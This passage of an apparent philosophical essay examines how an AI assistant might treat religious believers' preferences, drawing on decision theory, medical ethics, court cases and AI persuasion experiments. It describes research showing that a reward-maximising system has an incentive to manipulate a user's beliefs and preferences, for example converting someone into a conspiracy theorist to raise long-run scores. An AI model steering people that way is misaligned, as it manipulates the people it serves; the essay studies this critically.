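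Shaw (2019) raises a different objection in *Desire and Satisfaction*. Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. It sounds wrong to say that this meal satisfied his earlier desire, and just as wrong to say that going to bed without eating would have frustrated it. McDaniel and Bradley take such cases as evidence for cancelled desires. Shaw thinks they show only that "satisfied" has several senses. It can mean that what Tom wanted happened, or that his desire ended in the normal way, through eating. The meal satisfies his desire in the first sense but not the second, because the desire had already ended.

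Shaw's argument is about desires that depend on our continuing to have them, so it doesn't settle what to say about Santa. But the distinction between ending a desire and satisfying it is useful for anyone designing a system to satisfy people. A pill that removed Tom's appetite would end his desire without satisfying it. Shaw repeats Wittgenstein's joke against Bertrand Russell that if a punch in the stomach took away my wish for an apple, the punch must have been what I wanted. Talking someone out of her faith may also end her longing for God. A system that measured its success by whether people still longed for things would count this as giving her what she wanted.

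### When the model breaks

Crossing out one variable is simple if everything else stays in place, but a person may describe almost everything she cares about in terms of something that turns out not to exist. An ontological crisis is the discovery that something one's values refer to does not exist, or is not the kind of thing one supposed. The main technical treatment is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Someone then gives it a better, quantum model that may not mention atoms, and it has no way to tell which of the new model's states are good.

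The agent could avoid the problem if its goals were defined only in terms of its own perceptions, which don't change when its model of the world does. De Blanc rejects this because we build machines to affect the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in that the machine might manipulate.

He tries instead to translate the old goal into the new model. Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The agent has a utility function U, which gives a value to every state in O₀. The translation is a map φ that takes each state in O₁ and returns probabilities over the states in O₀ that it might correspond to. The value of a new state s is then an average over its old counterparts:

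new value of s = Σ (probability that s corresponds to old state o × U(o))

To find φ, de Blanc looks for maps in both directions between the two models that make their predictions match as closely as possible. These predictions cover the results of every action and what the agent will see.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best map between the old and new locations, found in ten runs of a simple search, matches each old end to the same end of the new corridor and divides the new middle location almost equally between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end gets a value of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand one step in from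 the left, the same map would give that location a value of 1 and the new middle location about 0.5, which is harder to interpret.

The corridor's right-hand end still exists in the new model, but when a religion is false, something the believer valued doesn't exist. Suppose a woman's old model has two states, "praying while Mary listens" and "not praying", and her new one has "praying while nobody listens" and "not praying". If she can do and observe the same things in both, the models have the same structure, and de Blanc requires the map between them to preserve that structure. The method would then give praying to nobody the full value of praying to Mary. It misses her loss because it compares what the models predict, not what she cares about. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and offers it to get other people thinking about the problem.

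It is also unclear how severe a crisis losing faith in a god would be. The entry *Ontological crisis* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example, in which goals suddenly become obsolete or even meaningless. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, disputed this in December 2012. He thinks that a world of oneself, other people and inert matter is not so different from one that also has gods, because the number of gods is just zero. He contrasts this with a robot that collects loose change. The robot crashes when a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, because its goal refers to coins and the new model contains none.

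Losing belief in God can be a large change to a person's values, even though it removes only one object from her picture of the world. A person who derives every "ought" from the rule that we should do what God wants would be left with no basic moral rule. A person who ranks avoiding God's displeasure above everything else would be left with only the considerations she had used as tie-breakers. There is reason to doubt that many people are like this, since believers often do what they think God forbids. For most of them, pleasing God is probably one aim among many, and the others would remain.

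### Rewinding to an earlier feeling

Yudkowsky is more hopeful about these crises. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* presents his principle that learning what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value. Imagine people who care deeply that the world is warm, and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because they think this means heat doesn't exist, or they could accept that heat is this motion and go on caring about it. Yudkowsky recommends the second response and doesn't regard it as settling for less, since warm things are still as warm as they were before the discovery.

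Nobody has shown that God is made of something unexpected, though, and in the case we are considering, God doesn't exist. Yudkowsky addresses this with a variation in which people had come to believe that heat is a fluid, caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. When science disproves caloric, they should return to the good feelings about warmth they had before the false theory and attach them to what heat really is, rather than find the fluid most similar to caloric and value that.

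Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to someone who believes that goodness is whatever God commands. If she discovers that there is no God, she can mourn God's absence forever, find the nearest thing to a god and obey that, or "rewind" to the emotions and intuitions that made the theory attractive and work out what they apply to in the world as it is. Yudkowsky expects most confused people to prefer rewinding. He admits that each option is consistent once someone has adopted it, so she can't choose between them on grounds of coherence. He can only appeal to what seems sensible to someone who hasn't decided yet.

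Rewinding works well when a person has earlier values to return to. A convert may remember loving fairness or fearing death before he heard of God. A woman whose parents taught her to pray before she could read may have no feelings about goodness that are older than her feelings about God. Yudkowsky considers a similar case, but with aliens who are born with a sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that right actions are those she commands. When they begin to doubt that she is omniscient, they can't rewind their obedience, because they never adopted it as a theory about what is right. They might decide to obey queens who merely know a lot, or try to build a wiser one.

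Rewinding could also go too far. Arbital points out that Christian theology seems to have contributed to explicit opposition to slavery, and that people may have come to believe in equal rights partly because they thought God created all souls equal. A system that discarded every moral view with a false belief in its history might discard the belief in equal rights. But a system that kept every such view it could might end up with a mess of claims about who is going to hell. Arbital leaves open which moral theories to keep, and discusses letting one person look at the results before anyone chooses a rule.

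### The missing cake and the unwelcome heir

Thane Ruthenis, who works on AI alignment, makes the stronger claim that real values survive every change of this kind, and that only beliefs and plans change. We didn't stop valuing people when we learned that they are collections of atoms and not immortal souls. He compares a believer who loses God to a boy who walks home from school looking forward to a cake his mother promised to bake, only to find that she was too busy to make it. The boy's values stay the same, but he learns that the world contains less of what he values than he thought, and perhaps he bakes a cake himself. Likewise, former believers would still value a being like God if there were one.

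If Ruthenis is right, decomposing desires is less attractive than it looks. The boy still wants cake, and it would be odd to split his wish into wishes for sweetness and his mother's attention, provide both, and call it fulfilled. In McDaniel and Bradley's terms, his desire is frustrated and not cancelled. A believer's desire for God would also remain after correction, with nothing to satisfy it. An honest system would keep recording that desire while helping her with her other desires.

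Critics of the comparison reply that a cake is only one good thing among many, whereas God is supposed to be what makes other things good. One of them imagines a robot that values only pleasant experiences, and then learns that no being in its universe has experiences or ever could. It has nothing left to value. Ruthenis accepts this, and says that the universe is simply worthless to such a robot. He adds that someone who values things only because God commands them values them as means. Both replies protect his claim that values don't change, but they give a system nothing to keep for a believer who really is like the robot. (Another participant suggested that a god could go on mattering as an abstract object, which depends partly on what religious statements mean.)

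A further objection is that the person who comes out of the crisis isn't the one who went in. A committed believer may be unable to imagine herself without God. The woman she would become might use the same name and insist that nothing important had changed, but the believer wouldn't accept her as a successor. To the believer, one agent has died and another has taken over her body. Ruthenis isn't persuaded, because a religion might well teach people to think this way to keep them from leaving, and the apostate may later deny that she was replaced. He expects her deepest values to have guided the rebuilding.

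Neither woman's word settles the question, because each is judging by what she now believes. Ruthenis's claim is also hard to test, because he suggests that values may simply be whatever survives such changes, and by that definition nothing could count as losing one. But the objection limits what decomposition can justify. Suppose an assistant tells a believer which parts of her faith it thinks would survive, and she says the list leaves out everything that matters. The assistant can't answer that a future self she rejects would be happy with the list. It may still be right that God doesn't exist, but it has no grounds for claiming that the list is what she wanted all along.

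### What a person already wants separately

Decomposition is well justified when a person already wants the part for its own sake and shows this in situations where the belief plays no role. An assistant has good reason to think that the sick woman likes singing if she sings in a secular choir all year, but much less reason if she has only ever sung hymns. If the grateful believer also writes to her old teachers, she probably has the general preference that Armstrong hopes to find. The woman with the violin learned to play on it, so she may want to repair it even if it wasn't her great-grandfather's, though she might not pay as much.

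Preferences that depend on authority need to be checked one at a time. A man may keep a weekly day of rest because he believes God commanded it, and after thirty years love the long lunches with his family. If he would insist on keeping the lunches even after his priest excused him from the rule, he will probably still want them if he stops believing in the command. He may have followed another command only out of obedience, in which case that preference has no separate part to keep.

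The method works worst when the thing a person wants is itself part of the false belief. Even the ecstatic feeling, which Armstrong keeps without hesitation, may be joy at being with God. An assistant could produce a similar feeling with a concert or a drug, but that would be the kind of illusion Harsanyi thinks people would not settle for. An assistant can reasonably offer the pilgrim at the grotto candles, hymns and friends, which may all be worth having, but it would be wrong to tell her that they are what she meant by being near Mary.

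## The case for honouring the preference as it stands

On the third answer, the assistant books the trip to Lourdes because the woman asked it to. It can tell her what it knows about the cures, but if she still wants to go, it acts on that wish, not on what she would want if she were better informed or on only the parts of her wish worth keeping. Defenders think that a system built to give people what they want should serve the people who exist, and that a version of the woman without her faith is somebody else's idea of her.

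### Most people are religious

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and an atheist, applied this argument to AI in 2022. Researchers say they want to align AI with human values. By Miller's count, which is slightly higher than Pew's, over 80% of people are religious, and many of them get their most important values from their religion. He concludes that a system that discards those values is not aligned with humanity. Miller thinks researchers overlook this because so few of them are religious. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety, 86% were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Researchers' usual examples of human preferences are staying alive, ordering pizza and getting to the airport. Miller suggests that a devout Buddhist might instead ask an AI system for help in escaping the illusion that preferences matter.

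Harsanyi could accept all of this and still want to inform believers' preferences before counting them. Miller responds that a system that serves people's idealised values isn't aligned with those people at all. He calls it a technology for "moral enhancement" or "political indoctrination", and he expects some powerful elite would choose the ideal. Believers also have their own ideas about how to improve people's thinking, which might include more faith and more respect for tradition.

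Part of this is a dispute about the word "alignment", and CEV in any case would not argue anyone out of their religion. But somebody does have to decide what counts as being better informed. If Miller's survey figure is any guide, the people best placed to decide are far less religious than the people whose wishes they would be editing. (Wei Dai told Miller that he has the opposite worry, that AI might lock people into their present beliefs.)

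Miller also argues that for a devout Christian or Muslim, nothing an AI system could do in this life matters even a trillionth as much as getting into heaven. Learning systems improve through feedback, but they can't get feedback from an afterlife about which of their actions helped anyone get there. Miller concludes that these systems can't incorporate such believers' true preferences, and that we won't have solved alignment until an AI system can.

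This confuses learning what someone wants with learning how to get it. A system can learn that a woman wants to go to heaven from what she says and does, just as an executor can follow a will without feedback from the person who wrote it. It can't learn which actions would get her there, but her church has no data from the afterlife either, and she relies on scripture and her priest. An assistant could rely on them too, and remind her about Mass or find her a confessor. The disadvantage is that if she is wrong, nothing will ever reveal that the hours the assistant spent on her salvation were wasted, whereas a medicine that doesn't work eventually produces disappointing results.

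### Actual desires

Many philosophers think that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, but they disagree about which wants count. In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), Chris Heathwood defends the view that our actual desires count, however badly informed they are. He counts only what people want for its own sake, so his view does not imply that the wrong medicine would be good for Ron, who wants it only to cure his pneumonia. Heathwood also separates what is good for someone in itself from what is good for them overall. A man who longs for a dessert that will make him ill gets something good by eating it, but eating it is bad for him overall because the illness frustrates most of his other desires for a week.

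If this works, philosophers don't need informed desires to explain ordinary mistakes. Appealing to informed desires also has awkward results. A better-educated version of me might love opera, but if opera bores me, a ticket does me no good. Railton's adviser would avoid buying me the ticket, but only by paying attention to what I actually like.

But the theory supports the third answer less than it seems to. The sick woman wants to bathe as a means to a cure, so Heathwood would give no weight to the bathing itself. If the water can't cure her, the trip is as bad for her on his view as on Harsanyi's. He would count another pilgrim's wish to be near Mary for its own sake, but nobody can satisfy that wish if there is no Mary.

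Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) defends a version of the desire theory on which a person benefits if she wants something and believes she has it. The pilgrim at the grotto is then doing well whether or not Mary exists, and correcting the pilgrim's belief would take something good from her. But this version also implies that a man whose wife and friends secretly despise him is doing well, provided he never finds out. Harsanyi thought hardly anyone would choose such a life.

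### Whose decision it is

A better defence of booking the trip is that the decision belongs to the woman, even if going is bad for her. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, notes that most people in the field think doctors should usually respect a patient's autonomous refusal of treatment, even when the doctors believe it is against her interests. He imagines Isobel, a widow of 60 with pneumonia. A short course of antibiotics would cure her, and she could then expect to live at least ten more years, but she refuses the treatment, saying she is tired of life. Pugh wants her doctors to ask why. If she is lonely, they might tell her about a befriending scheme. If she has considered such options and still refuses for reasons of her own, they should respect her decision.

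Isobel isn't wrong about any fact, though, and it is less clear that people govern themselves when they act on false beliefs. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), considers a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, we can pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. By the same reasoning, cancelling the sick woman's trip would not infringe her liberty, because she doesn't want a useless bath. But Mill adds that where the danger is uncertain, we should warn the man and let him decide for himself, and there is time to warn the woman too.

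Some philosophers deny that false beliefs reduce autonomy. A Catholic accepts a blood transfusion and a Jehovah's Witness refuses one, each because of what she thinks God allows. At least one of them is mistaken, yet they seem equally autonomous. It would be odd if we had to know what God allows to judge their autonomy. A false belief can still invalidate consent. A patient who thinks a biopsy involves no cutting hasn't agreed to be cut, whereas the Witness knows what she is refusing.

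### What courts decline to decide

In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a jury could judge the truth of religious beliefs. Prosecutors had charged the Ballard family, who led the I Am movement, with mail fraud for raising money by claiming supernatural healing powers. As Quimbee's *United States v. Ballard* recounts, the trial judge did not let the jurors consider whether the Ballards' religious claims were true. He told them to convict if they found that the Ballards didn't sincerely believe the claims, and they did. An appeal court reversed the convictions, but the Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge that the jury should not consider whether the claims were true. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Ballard*, the ruling established that courts cannot examine the truth of religious beliefs.

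Two of the dissenting opinions raise problems that an AI system would also have. Chief Justice Stone thought some religious claims could be tested with ordinary evidence. If the Ballards said they had cured hundreds of people, prosecutors should be free to show they had cured nobody. The claim that Lourdes water heals is similar, and a system that refused to examine it just because it is religious would withhold useful information from the sick woman. Justice Jackson, who would have dismissed the indictment, doubted that jurors could judge sincerity without judging truth, since people tend to doubt that anyone sincerely believes what they themselves find incredible. A system that honoured only sincere religious preferences would risk the same bias against unfamiliar religions.

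The court could also leave undecided whether the Ballards' claims were true, because it only had to consider whether they were sincere. An assistant can't always do this. To plan the woman's journey home from Lourdes, it has to estimate whether she will still need a wheelchair. It could let her hopes decide whether she goes and use its own estimate to decide whether to arrange a wheelchair, which she would probably be glad to have.

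### Refusing blood

Jehovah's Witnesses believe that several Bible passages, including an instruction in Acts to abstain from blood, forbid transfusions. Bock (2012), in *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*, repeats an estimate that about a thousand of them die each year as a result. He says that they value life highly and usually want vigorous treatment of other kinds. They also differ about what the rule covers. Many accept dialysis, and each decides individually about albumin, a protein taken from blood. So a system that honours their preferences has to ask each patient, since it can't infer the answer from their religion alone.

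Competent adults in many countries have a legal right to refuse medical treatment. Pugh quotes the English judge Lord Donaldson, who held that this right exists whether the patient's reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". American patients have a right to refuse blood, although *Ethics in the operating room*, a review of the medical literature, notes that surgeons can't always tell what a patient wanted.

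Pugh's example is Jack, a Witness of 32 who has lost a lot of blood in a car accident. He is conscious, and knows that he will die without a transfusion. He refuses because he believes that accepting another person's blood would keep him out of the afterlife. If he is right, refusing is obviously the better choice. Suppose that fifty more years of life would be worth 50 to him, and that he values eternal life at only a million. Suppose also that he will get eternal life only if his religion is right and he refuses. Refusing is then the better choice as long as he gives his religion a probability above

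50 / 1,000,000 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. The sick woman would cancel her trip if her estimate of a cure fell below one in twenty, but Jack could lose most of his faith and still have reason to refuse.

*Jehovah's Witnesses and Their Compliance with Regulations on Smoking and Blood Treatment* reports that Witnesses don't consider it a sin to be transfused against one's will. So if the doctors transfused Jack by force, he would have his fifty years and keep his place in the afterlife, even if everything he believes is true. Bock makes this argument about the children of Witnesses. Doctors and courts usually overrule parents who refuse blood for a child, and Bock thinks they are right to, partly because the transfusion can save the child's life without putting their eternal life at risk.

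Few people would say the same about Jack. He may want to obey God for the sake of obeying, and being held down for a transfusion would be horrible. But suppose the doctors waited until he passed out, transfused him and never told him. Many people would still think they had wronged him, because he had the right to decide and had already decided. If so, autonomy matters for reasons other than getting people what they want, and a system that considered only outcomes would miss those reasons.

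### Should consent rest on rational beliefs?

Savulescu and Momeyer (1997), in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, argue that doctors should do more than give patients the facts. Doctors inform patients so that they will have true beliefs about their treatment. Facts do little for a patient who reasons badly about them, so doctors should also help patients think rationally. Savulescu and Momeyer allow that an autonomous choice can be irrational, but they think it should rest on rational beliefs.

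Bock sets out their two charges against the Witnesses' beliefs. The first is that the beliefs are inconsistent, because Witnesses refuse blood even though Christians drink the blood of Jesus at communion and Paul taught that believers are not slaves to the law. The second is that Witnesses read the Bible too literally and ignore evidence about its history and authors.

Bock easily answers the charge of inconsistency. Witnesses think the communion wine is only a symbol, and Paul, who criticised reliance on the old Jewish law, also passed on the instruction about blood. His response to the other charge is weaker. He says that only evidence from God or the afterlife could change a Witness's mind, which is close to admitting that the belief doesn't respond to the available evidence. But he points out that scientists reasonably keep a theory despite some anomalies, and that ordinary believers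 can reasonably defer to scholars they trust. Few patients, religious or not, would have their decisions respected if they first had to test their beliefs against rival views. Bock accepts that a religion would not be rational if it expelled members for discussing its teachings with outsiders, as one critic says the Witnesses do.

Pugh reports that Savulescu and Momeyer would respect Jack's refusal of a transfusion for moral reasons other than autonomy, since they think the refusal falls short of being autonomous. They would have the doctor point out the flaws in his reasoning, and they expect that many Witnesses whose beliefs became informed and rational would accept blood. So the practical dispute is over whether a doctor should question a patient's religion before honouring what he wants. In an article Bock summarises, Kate McMahon-Parkes objects that doctors aren't qualified to judge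 whether religious beliefs are rational, and that some religions give reason no authority over faith.

### Faith and delusion

Suppose another patient refuses blood because voices on the hospital radio have told him that accepting it would deprive him of eternal life. He believes the same thing as Jack, but his doctors would probably doubt that he was competent to refuse. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, supports their doubt. Its definition of a delusion, which Pugh quotes, excludes beliefs that other members of the person's culture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith.

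Pugh doesn't see why the number of people who hold a belief should affect whether one of them is autonomous. The rule also has odd results for new religions, since a founder's belief could count as a delusion until enough people shared it. The rule makes more sense as a rough guide to what caused a belief. Jack learned his from other people, as we learn most of what we know, while the other man's belief suggests that something has gone wrong with his mind. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it doesn't depend on whether either belief is true or well supported.

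Pugh himself defends Jack by arguing that religious faith isn't always ordinary belief. A person can choose to live by an assumption that the evidence doesn't establish because she values the religious life it makes possible. He compares her to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. People with delusions don't seem to choose them for this kind of reason. But this kind of faith requires the believer to recognise that she lacks evidence, and many Witnesses presumably think the Bible gives them excellent evidence. Pugh's argument is therefore a stronger defence of a believer who knows she is taking a leap of faith than of one who has never had a doubt, although doctors honour both refusals.

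The law is also not fully neutral in practice. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to make the decision. Pugh contrasts Jack with Keira, an articulate woman with severe anorexia who knows that refusing food may kill her. A court could find that Keira lacks capacity because of her illness, but it could not find that Jack lacks capacity just because of his religion. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests* suggests that courts would also respect a Witness's decision more readily if she agreed to a life-saving transfusion than if she refused one, even if she would not endorse her agreement on reflection. If so, whether judges honour a preference as it stands sometimes depends mainly on whether they approve of it.

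### From doctors to machines

The rule about blood gives patients a right to refuse treatment but not to demand it. A doctor may not force medicine A on Ron, but doesn't have to prescribe B. An AI system that followed the same rule could not impose on people what they would want if better informed, but it could decline to help with a plan it thought rested on a mistake. That gives people much less than the third answer would. The sick woman wants help with her journey, and the Witnesses' right to refuse blood doesn't show that she is entitled to that help. The better argument for helping her is that the trip is legal and fairly harmless, and she is paying for it. Preferences that would harm other people need separate treatment.

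Part of the case for deferring to patients is that doctors know little about them. Pugh considers the worry that doctors who had to judge a patient's rationality would treat disagreement with them as irrational. He thinks a surprising decision should lead doctors to ask more questions, and he recommends looking at how it fits with the patient's other beliefs and values. He admits that this takes time that medical teams may not have. An AI system might have plenty of time, and years of a person's messages to read. If lack of knowledge and time were the only reasons for deference, a system that knew someone well enough could stop deferring.

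But a system that could predict perfectly what Jack would say about any verse in the Bible might have no more evidence about the afterlife than his doctor has. It could also do far more damage if it were wrong. A doctor who misjudges Jack's religion harms one patient, who might have asked for a second opinion. A system that advises hundreds of millions of people could make the same mistake about everyone who shares his faith, and they might have nowhere else to go. In this respect it would be more like a government than a doctor, and the rule in *Ballard* exists to limit what governments can do to believers.

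A powerful system could also affect what people want before it honours their preferences. Lord Donaldson's remark about irrational reasons comes from the case of Miss T, who was not a Jehovah's Witness but whose mother was. After spending time alone with her mother in hospital, Miss T refused a blood transfusion. The court let the doctors give her one, partly because it thought her mother's influence had overpowered her own will. An assistant that talks to someone every day could have more influence than Miss T's mother, and use it without intending to. If it has answered the sick woman's questions about her illness for a year, its answers and omissions may be part of why she wants to go to Lourdes, so her request alone doesn't justify booking the trip.

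## The case for letting believers revise their own beliefs

Under the fourth answer, the woman bound for Lourdes decides for herself what to believe, and the system makes sure she can still change her mind. It doesn't act on the preferences she would have if she were better informed. If she begins to doubt the water next spring, or becomes more devout, the system adapts to her new beliefs.

For a single trip, letting a believer revise her own beliefs looks much like doing what she asks, but the difference appears over years. People adopt, leave and switch religions, often after talking to someone, who may now be an AI assistant. Some defenders of this approach want the system only to protect the process of revising beliefs, while others want it to help people revise them.

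### Dai and Miller

Wei Dai raised the danger of lock-in when he replied to Miller's essay on religion and AI. Lock-in means fixing present beliefs or values so firmly that they become very hard to correct later. Dai agreed that religious values make alignment harder, but he feared that an AI would serve them blindly. For example, it might lock people into their current beliefs because they value faith.

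He suggested an alternative that he called half-baked. If we understood what good reasoning is, an AI could encourage people to reason well until they gave up their false religious beliefs and the values that rest on them. Or it could use its own good reasoning to talk them out of those beliefs. Miller, who objects to serving idealised values instead of actual ones, called this indoctrination.

Dai replied by distinguishing what he called "metaphilosophical paternalism" from indoctrination. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it works, and a metaphilosophically paternalistic AI would encourage good methods of reasoning, including good ways of forming beliefs and of dealing with people who disagree. Indoctrination encourages particular conclusions, such as a view about redistributing income. Dai would want a thorough theory of good reasoning before anyone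 tried metaphilosophical paternalism. He admitted that we are nowhere near having one, and thought it a very long shot that we would before AI matches human abilities. In practice he expected indoctrination, because institutions have strong incentives to use AI for it.

The distinction is useful, but Dai's original suggestion blurs it by naming the conclusion that good reasoning will reach. A teacher who chose her logic lessons because she expected them to produce atheists would be promoting atheism. One test is whether a system would go on teaching a method if its pupils became more devout. (Whether everyone who reasoned well would end up agreeing is a separate question.)

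Methods of reasoning aren't neutral between religions, since some believers put faith above reason. A system could instead begin with the standards a believer already uses. For example, if she judges medicines by how many patients recover, it could ask whether she wants to judge the water at Lourdes the same way, and she could say no.

### People who don't want to reflect

Believers can revise their beliefs only if they are willing to think about them. Dai doubts that many people are, and thinks many want to protect their values from examination. He thinks people often hold false beliefs as part of a competition for status within their group, not as innocent mistakes. He mentions an intelligent and successful acquaintance who believed that COVID vaccines would kill two-thirds of everyone. In the past, he says, people showed their loyalty by going to church constantly and avoiding sceptics.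 He worries that they will soon show it by asking their AI systems to lock in their beliefs.

Dai recalls putting this worry to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who said roughly that he didn't think many people would want their AI to do that. Neither had any data. But some people surely would, and in their case the fourth answer differs from the third. Suppose a man tells his assistant to hide every article that criticises his religion. An assistant that honours preferences as they stand would do it, and so far his request is much like cancelling a newspaper. But if he also tells it to ignore any later request to see the articles, an assistant that protects his ability to change his mind would have to refuse that second instruction.

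His children are a harder case, since they haven't asked for anything. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a future household AI that knows each family member's history and becomes the usual source of explanations. Its steady answers could make disagreement from outsiders easier to dismiss, and the children might meet fewer viewpoints than any generation before them. Parents have always chosen what their children hear about God, but children have also heard other views from neighbours, teachers and library books.

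### How helping turns into steering

A system could change someone's religion without anyone intending it to, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains how. Most methods give a system one fixed reward function, which scores its actions. Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The system's actions can change θ, and the person may then score the same action differently.

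Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Now suppose the system tries to maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, roughly as a recommender system does with clicks. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still dislikes them, and each later one scores 100. After three steps the total is

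−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

The sum would be the same if the system showed him sermons, or videos by atheists. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which a person can change only once. If the person's average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change. An assistant trained to maximise long-run satisfaction could therefore push people towards whichever religion, or lack of one, made them easiest to satisfy.

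Carroll and colleagues compare eight things a system might maximise instead. Three of them roughly match answers to our question:

- The system could score everything by the person's initial preferences, which is close to honouring the preference as it stands. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and will convert him back if he ever stops. That is lock-in.
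- It could use one privileged set of preferences, which is close to correcting the belief first. Carroll and colleagues put CEV here, and object that somebody has to choose which set to privilege.
- It could use the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing, which is close to letting believers revise their own beliefs. But the system then gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond what they would have managed without it.

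A system that relies on people's natural preferences can still steer them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. If he would have kept this ambition without the system, a system that judged his life by that ambition would encourage him to write, and he would come to wish it hadn't.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a much stricter rule. The system may act only if every version of the person that could result would like the action at least as much as inaction. In Bob's case, the rule allows the system only to do nothing. A devout man and the sceptic he might become would both want help with his taxes, but they would probably disagree about whether an assistant should have recommended a book of biblical criticism.

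No formula of this kind can distinguish good influence from bad on its own. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe a change that looks sinister or welcome, depending on the story attached to it. The same numbers could describe a teenager joining a violent sect or leaving one.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on how. One limit, epistemic integrity, applies to the factual beliefs behind people's preferences:

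expected error after an interaction ≤ error before it

So a system must not make such beliefs less accurate, and may improve them where it has reliable evidence. Kanwal and Tran apply this only to factual error, not to moral disagreement, and advise caution where evidence is scarce. Another limit, bounded influence, caps how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from where they would have gone under a baseline, such as a system that intervenes very little or, in education, a human tutor.

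These limits can conflict. Suppose a man asks how his scriptures came to be written, gets an accurate answer, and loses his faith within a week. His beliefs may have become more accurate, but his preferences have changed a lot very quickly. If the limits are read literally, the assistant would have to withhold the answer, because they forbid rapid changes in preferences and require only that his errors not get worse. A more sensible baseline would be what a good librarian would do, which is give him the same answer. His sudden change would then not count against the assistant, but sending him unrequested articles every morning would.

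Kanwal and Tran also want people to approve, at the end, of how the system has influenced them. Approval alone can't be enough, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve.

### What happens when AI systems argue with people

These worries matter more because people can change their minds while talking to a machine. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. They first wrote down their reasons for believing it, and the model argued against those reasons. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average, according to the paper's manuscript. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reports that in a second experiment, belief ratings fell by 19.4% among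 people who discussed their theory and by 2.9% among those who discussed something else.

People might simply have deferred to a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a follow-up in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a human expert, but this made no significant difference. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* even concludes that the method works despite people knowing they are talking to an AI.

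Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then looked for the ingredient that does the work, in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and in the first experiment different groups got different versions of it:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard version, with evidence and arguments | 10.9 |
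| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants think of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI has instructions to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one, though the experiment was too small to detect modest differences. In the second experiment, a single written message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. So a system can be open about its aims, or not try to persuade at all, and still help people correct their beliefs.

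Most people kept their theory but held it less firmly. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side after a full conversation, compared with 1.5% of those who had discussed something unrelated.

Costello and colleagues also have evidence on Dai's claim that people protect their beliefs. They returned to participants in the 2024 research who had answered questions about open-mindedness, including whether beliefs matter more than the evidence against them. The more open-minded participants changed more, but even those well below average in open-mindedness moved by about 12 points. This is somewhat encouraging, but these people had agreed to take part in a study, and Dai worries about people who arrange never to hear the argument.

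### Would it work on faith?

None of these experiments set out to change anyone's belief in God. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the effect on conspiracy beliefs did not detectably depend on how religious people were, which suggests that believers respond to evidence about other subjects much as everyone else does. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand (2025) reports that conversations with an AI also reduced belief in conspiracy theories about Jews, in a study of 1,224 Americans who endorsed them. These theories have deep ties to religious identity, but giving up a libel about Jews is very different from giving up belief in God. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, mentions separate research which suggests that exposure to robot preachers weakens religious commitment. If so, AI can affect faith without arguing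 against it.

Arguments will probably have less effect on religion, for two reasons. First, if arguments change minds mainly through facts, they should work better on claims that facts can test, such as cures at Lourdes, than on whether Mary hears prayers. Second, some beliefs do more than describe the world. Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, told Nautilus about "functional" beliefs, such as those that tie people to a community. A man whose family and friends all belong to his church has a lot to lose by changing his mind.

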